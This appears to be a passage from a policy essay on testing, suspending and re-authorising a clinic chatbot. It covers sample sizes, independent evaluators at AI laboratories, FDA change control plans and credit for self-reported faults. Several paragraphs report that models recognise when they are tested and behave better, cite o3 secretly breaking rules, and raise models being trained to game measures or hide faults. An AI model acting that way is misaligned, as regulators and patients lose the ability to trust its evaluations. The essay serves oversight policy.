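That test is harsh even for a good product. A chatbot that fails once in 20,000 conversations is twice as safe as the regulator requires, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Allowing one failure in about 47,000 trials would be fairer and would support the same claim. The tester must also count every attempt. A chatbot that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 has a 5 per cent chance of passing the 30,000-trial test, so a firm that could retake it 14 times and report only the best result would probably pass.

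The trials have to be independent, which is harder to arrange than running a large number of them. If testers write 300 scenarios and run each 100 times, they have 30,000 conversations but only 300 independent chances to come across a dangerous subject, such as a recent meal. Even if none of those scenarios causes trouble, up to 1 per cent of all possible scenarios could still cause it.

Generating the conversations is easy, but someone has to judge them. A nurse who spent a minute on each of 30,000 transcripts would need 500 hours. An AI model could do most of the reading, but if it misses a fifth of the failures, the firm needs 37,500 trials with no detected failures, instead of 30,000, to support the same claim.

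The acceptable failure rate depends on how many people use the product. If a firm's chatbot has 200 chest-pain conversations a year and fails in one of every 10,000, it would fail about once in 50 years. If 41 such firms shared a model with that failure rate, there would be a failure roughly every 15 months.

### Why a product can pass and still fail patients

Real patients misspell words, change the subject and mention the pain in passing, unlike the tidy test messages engineers write. Safeguards can also weaken during a long conversation, as PIRG found with AI toys, and short tests would miss this. Testers also need access to the whole product. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that testing a model without its surrounding software can miss that software's effects.

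Some models also recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recalls joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness changes models' behaviour. In one experiment, published in 2025, training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model secretly broke rules from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also stated more often that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself improved its behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. The experiment did not test medical advice, so it is only indirect evidence about the clinic chatbot, but a model that behaves better in tests could also be more cautious with an obviously invented patient.

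A company can make the problem worse by training its model on the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether AI companies' training has only taught models to game the published measures of good behaviour. The regulator should therefore keep its scenarios secret and replace them after each retest. Old conversations with real patients, with names removed, would be harder for a model to recognize as tests.

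Showing that a model can't do something dangerous is harder still, which matters when a government has withdrawn the model over cyberattacks or weapons. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates advanced models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. It could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results and would have needed harder tasks to do so.

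These limits are a reason to restore authorization gradually. After the retest, the chatbot could discuss symptoms again while a nurse reads every conversation that mentions chest pain. The firm would collect evidence from real patients, and the nurse would catch most of the failures that the tests had missed.

### When the model changes after the test

A test result covers one combination of model, instructions and other software. If the firm switches to another developer's model, it has to repeat the product test, even if the new one is better on average. A product like Kumma, which let its owners choose the model, needs a test for each option.

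If the laboratory updates its model without notice, it should pay for the retests and take responsibility for failures that the firm had no chance to catch. The firm can still protect itself by testing the model on 150 chest-pain conversations every night. If an update raised the failure rate to 2 per cent, that test would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the problem on the first night, but it would almost certainly miss a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

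Under the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification needs a new assessment unless the original one planned for it. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical devices plan ahead in more detail. Congress gave it clear authority to do so in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance on AI devices two years later. A company submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. The plan has to cover:

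- which changes the company intends to make
- how it will collect data, retrain and test the device, what results count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users
- what benefits and risks the changes bring, separately and together

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device passes. If an update fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also can't use the plan to give the device a new intended use, and the FDA must review any significant change to the plan.

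For the clinic chatbot, a plan might cover retraining on new patient messages to recognize more ways of describing chest pain, but not turning a booking assistant into a tool that diagnoses heart disease. Replacing the laboratory's model with its successor would be harder to cover, because the FDA expects specific changes that a company can test, and the firm can hardly describe a model that the laboratory hasn't built yet. The firm could describe the test that any successor must pass, but the FDA might not accept such an open-ended plan. After a suspension, requiring approval for every update would be sensible until the firm had a clean record again.

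### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Whoever retests a defective model needs access to more than the finished product. Training records would help the tester judge whether the laboratory had removed a fault or taught the model to hide it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Two laboratories began giving outsiders this kind of access in autumn 2026.

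On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six evaluators from METR would get access much like an employee's. They work in Anthropic's offices, and the company can't veto what they publish. It can require them to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that under earlier terms Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, although it removed nothing.

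The first results show both the value and the limits of the new terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) partly contradicts the company, finding it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of its early warning thresholds. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. The company refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full version. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

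OpenAI followed on 16 November with narrower pilots for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit for which Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the visiting staff, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research has four months and a team of six. Its terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

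Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four assessor groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this work yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups.

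None of these evaluators can suspend or restore a model, and they mostly study whether models deceive people or escape control. Their access would still suit a retest after a model defect if the terms were changed to give the regulator the full findings. Some pages can be withheld from the public as long as the official making the decision has read them. The laboratory also shouldn't be able to delay that official's copy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it doesn't justify withholding the flaw from the regulator.

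### How long should a suspension last?

Suspension costs a firm little if it gets authorization back quickly. At $400,000 of profit a year, an eleven-day suspension, the length of FoloToy's pause, would cost the clinic firm about $12,000. Its chest-pain checks cost $4,000 a year and reduce the chance of an incident by two percentage points, so they would save the firm only $240 a year in expected suspension losses. The checks would pay for themselves only if the suspension lasted at least six months. If the regulator suspended only firms that had skipped the checks, about two and a half months would be enough, because doing the checks would remove the firm's entire 5 per cent risk of suspension.

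A long wait to regain authorization hurts small firms more than large ones. A small firm with $100,000 in the bank and $80,000 a month in wages runs out of money after about five weeks without income. A laboratory with other products to sell could wait a year. Long suspensions would therefore leave the market to large companies, including some with worse safety records.

The regulator can avoid much of this conflict by separating the repair from the punishment. The chatbot should stay off only until it passes the retest, and it could keep booking appointments in the meantime. If the firm was careless, it could then pay an $80,000 penalty in instalments out of later profits, and lose its authorization if it stopped paying. The regulator should also have a deadline of, say, 30 days after an independent tester passes the product. If it hasn't given written reasons for refusing by then, the firm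 should be able to return.

### Credit for reporting a failure

Severe penalties also give firms a reason to hide faults. If regulators discover one fault in four and the penalty is $100,000, staying silent costs the firm $25,000 on average. The firm will report the fault only if reporting costs less than that, so the regulator would have to cut the penalty for self-reported faults by more than three-quarters.

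American aviation has offered this kind of credit to individuals since the 1970s. Pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, though it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the past five years.

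Better evidence on companies comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine when a company finds, promptly discloses and corrects its own violation, though it can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies which reported themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Companies that were already improving may have been the most likely to come forward, so the waiver may explain only part of the improvement.

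AI companies already disclose some failures without such a scheme. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September and was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. But the break-in at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to OpenAI, and a twelve-person firm that nobody is watching has less reason to disclose its failures.

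A firm can also get too much credit for reporting its own fault. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept flying the planes for about another week, on 1,451 flights. Inspectors then found cracks in six of the planes. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. A clinic firm that reports a chest-pain fault should therefore switch off its symptom advice the same day or lose the credit for reporting.
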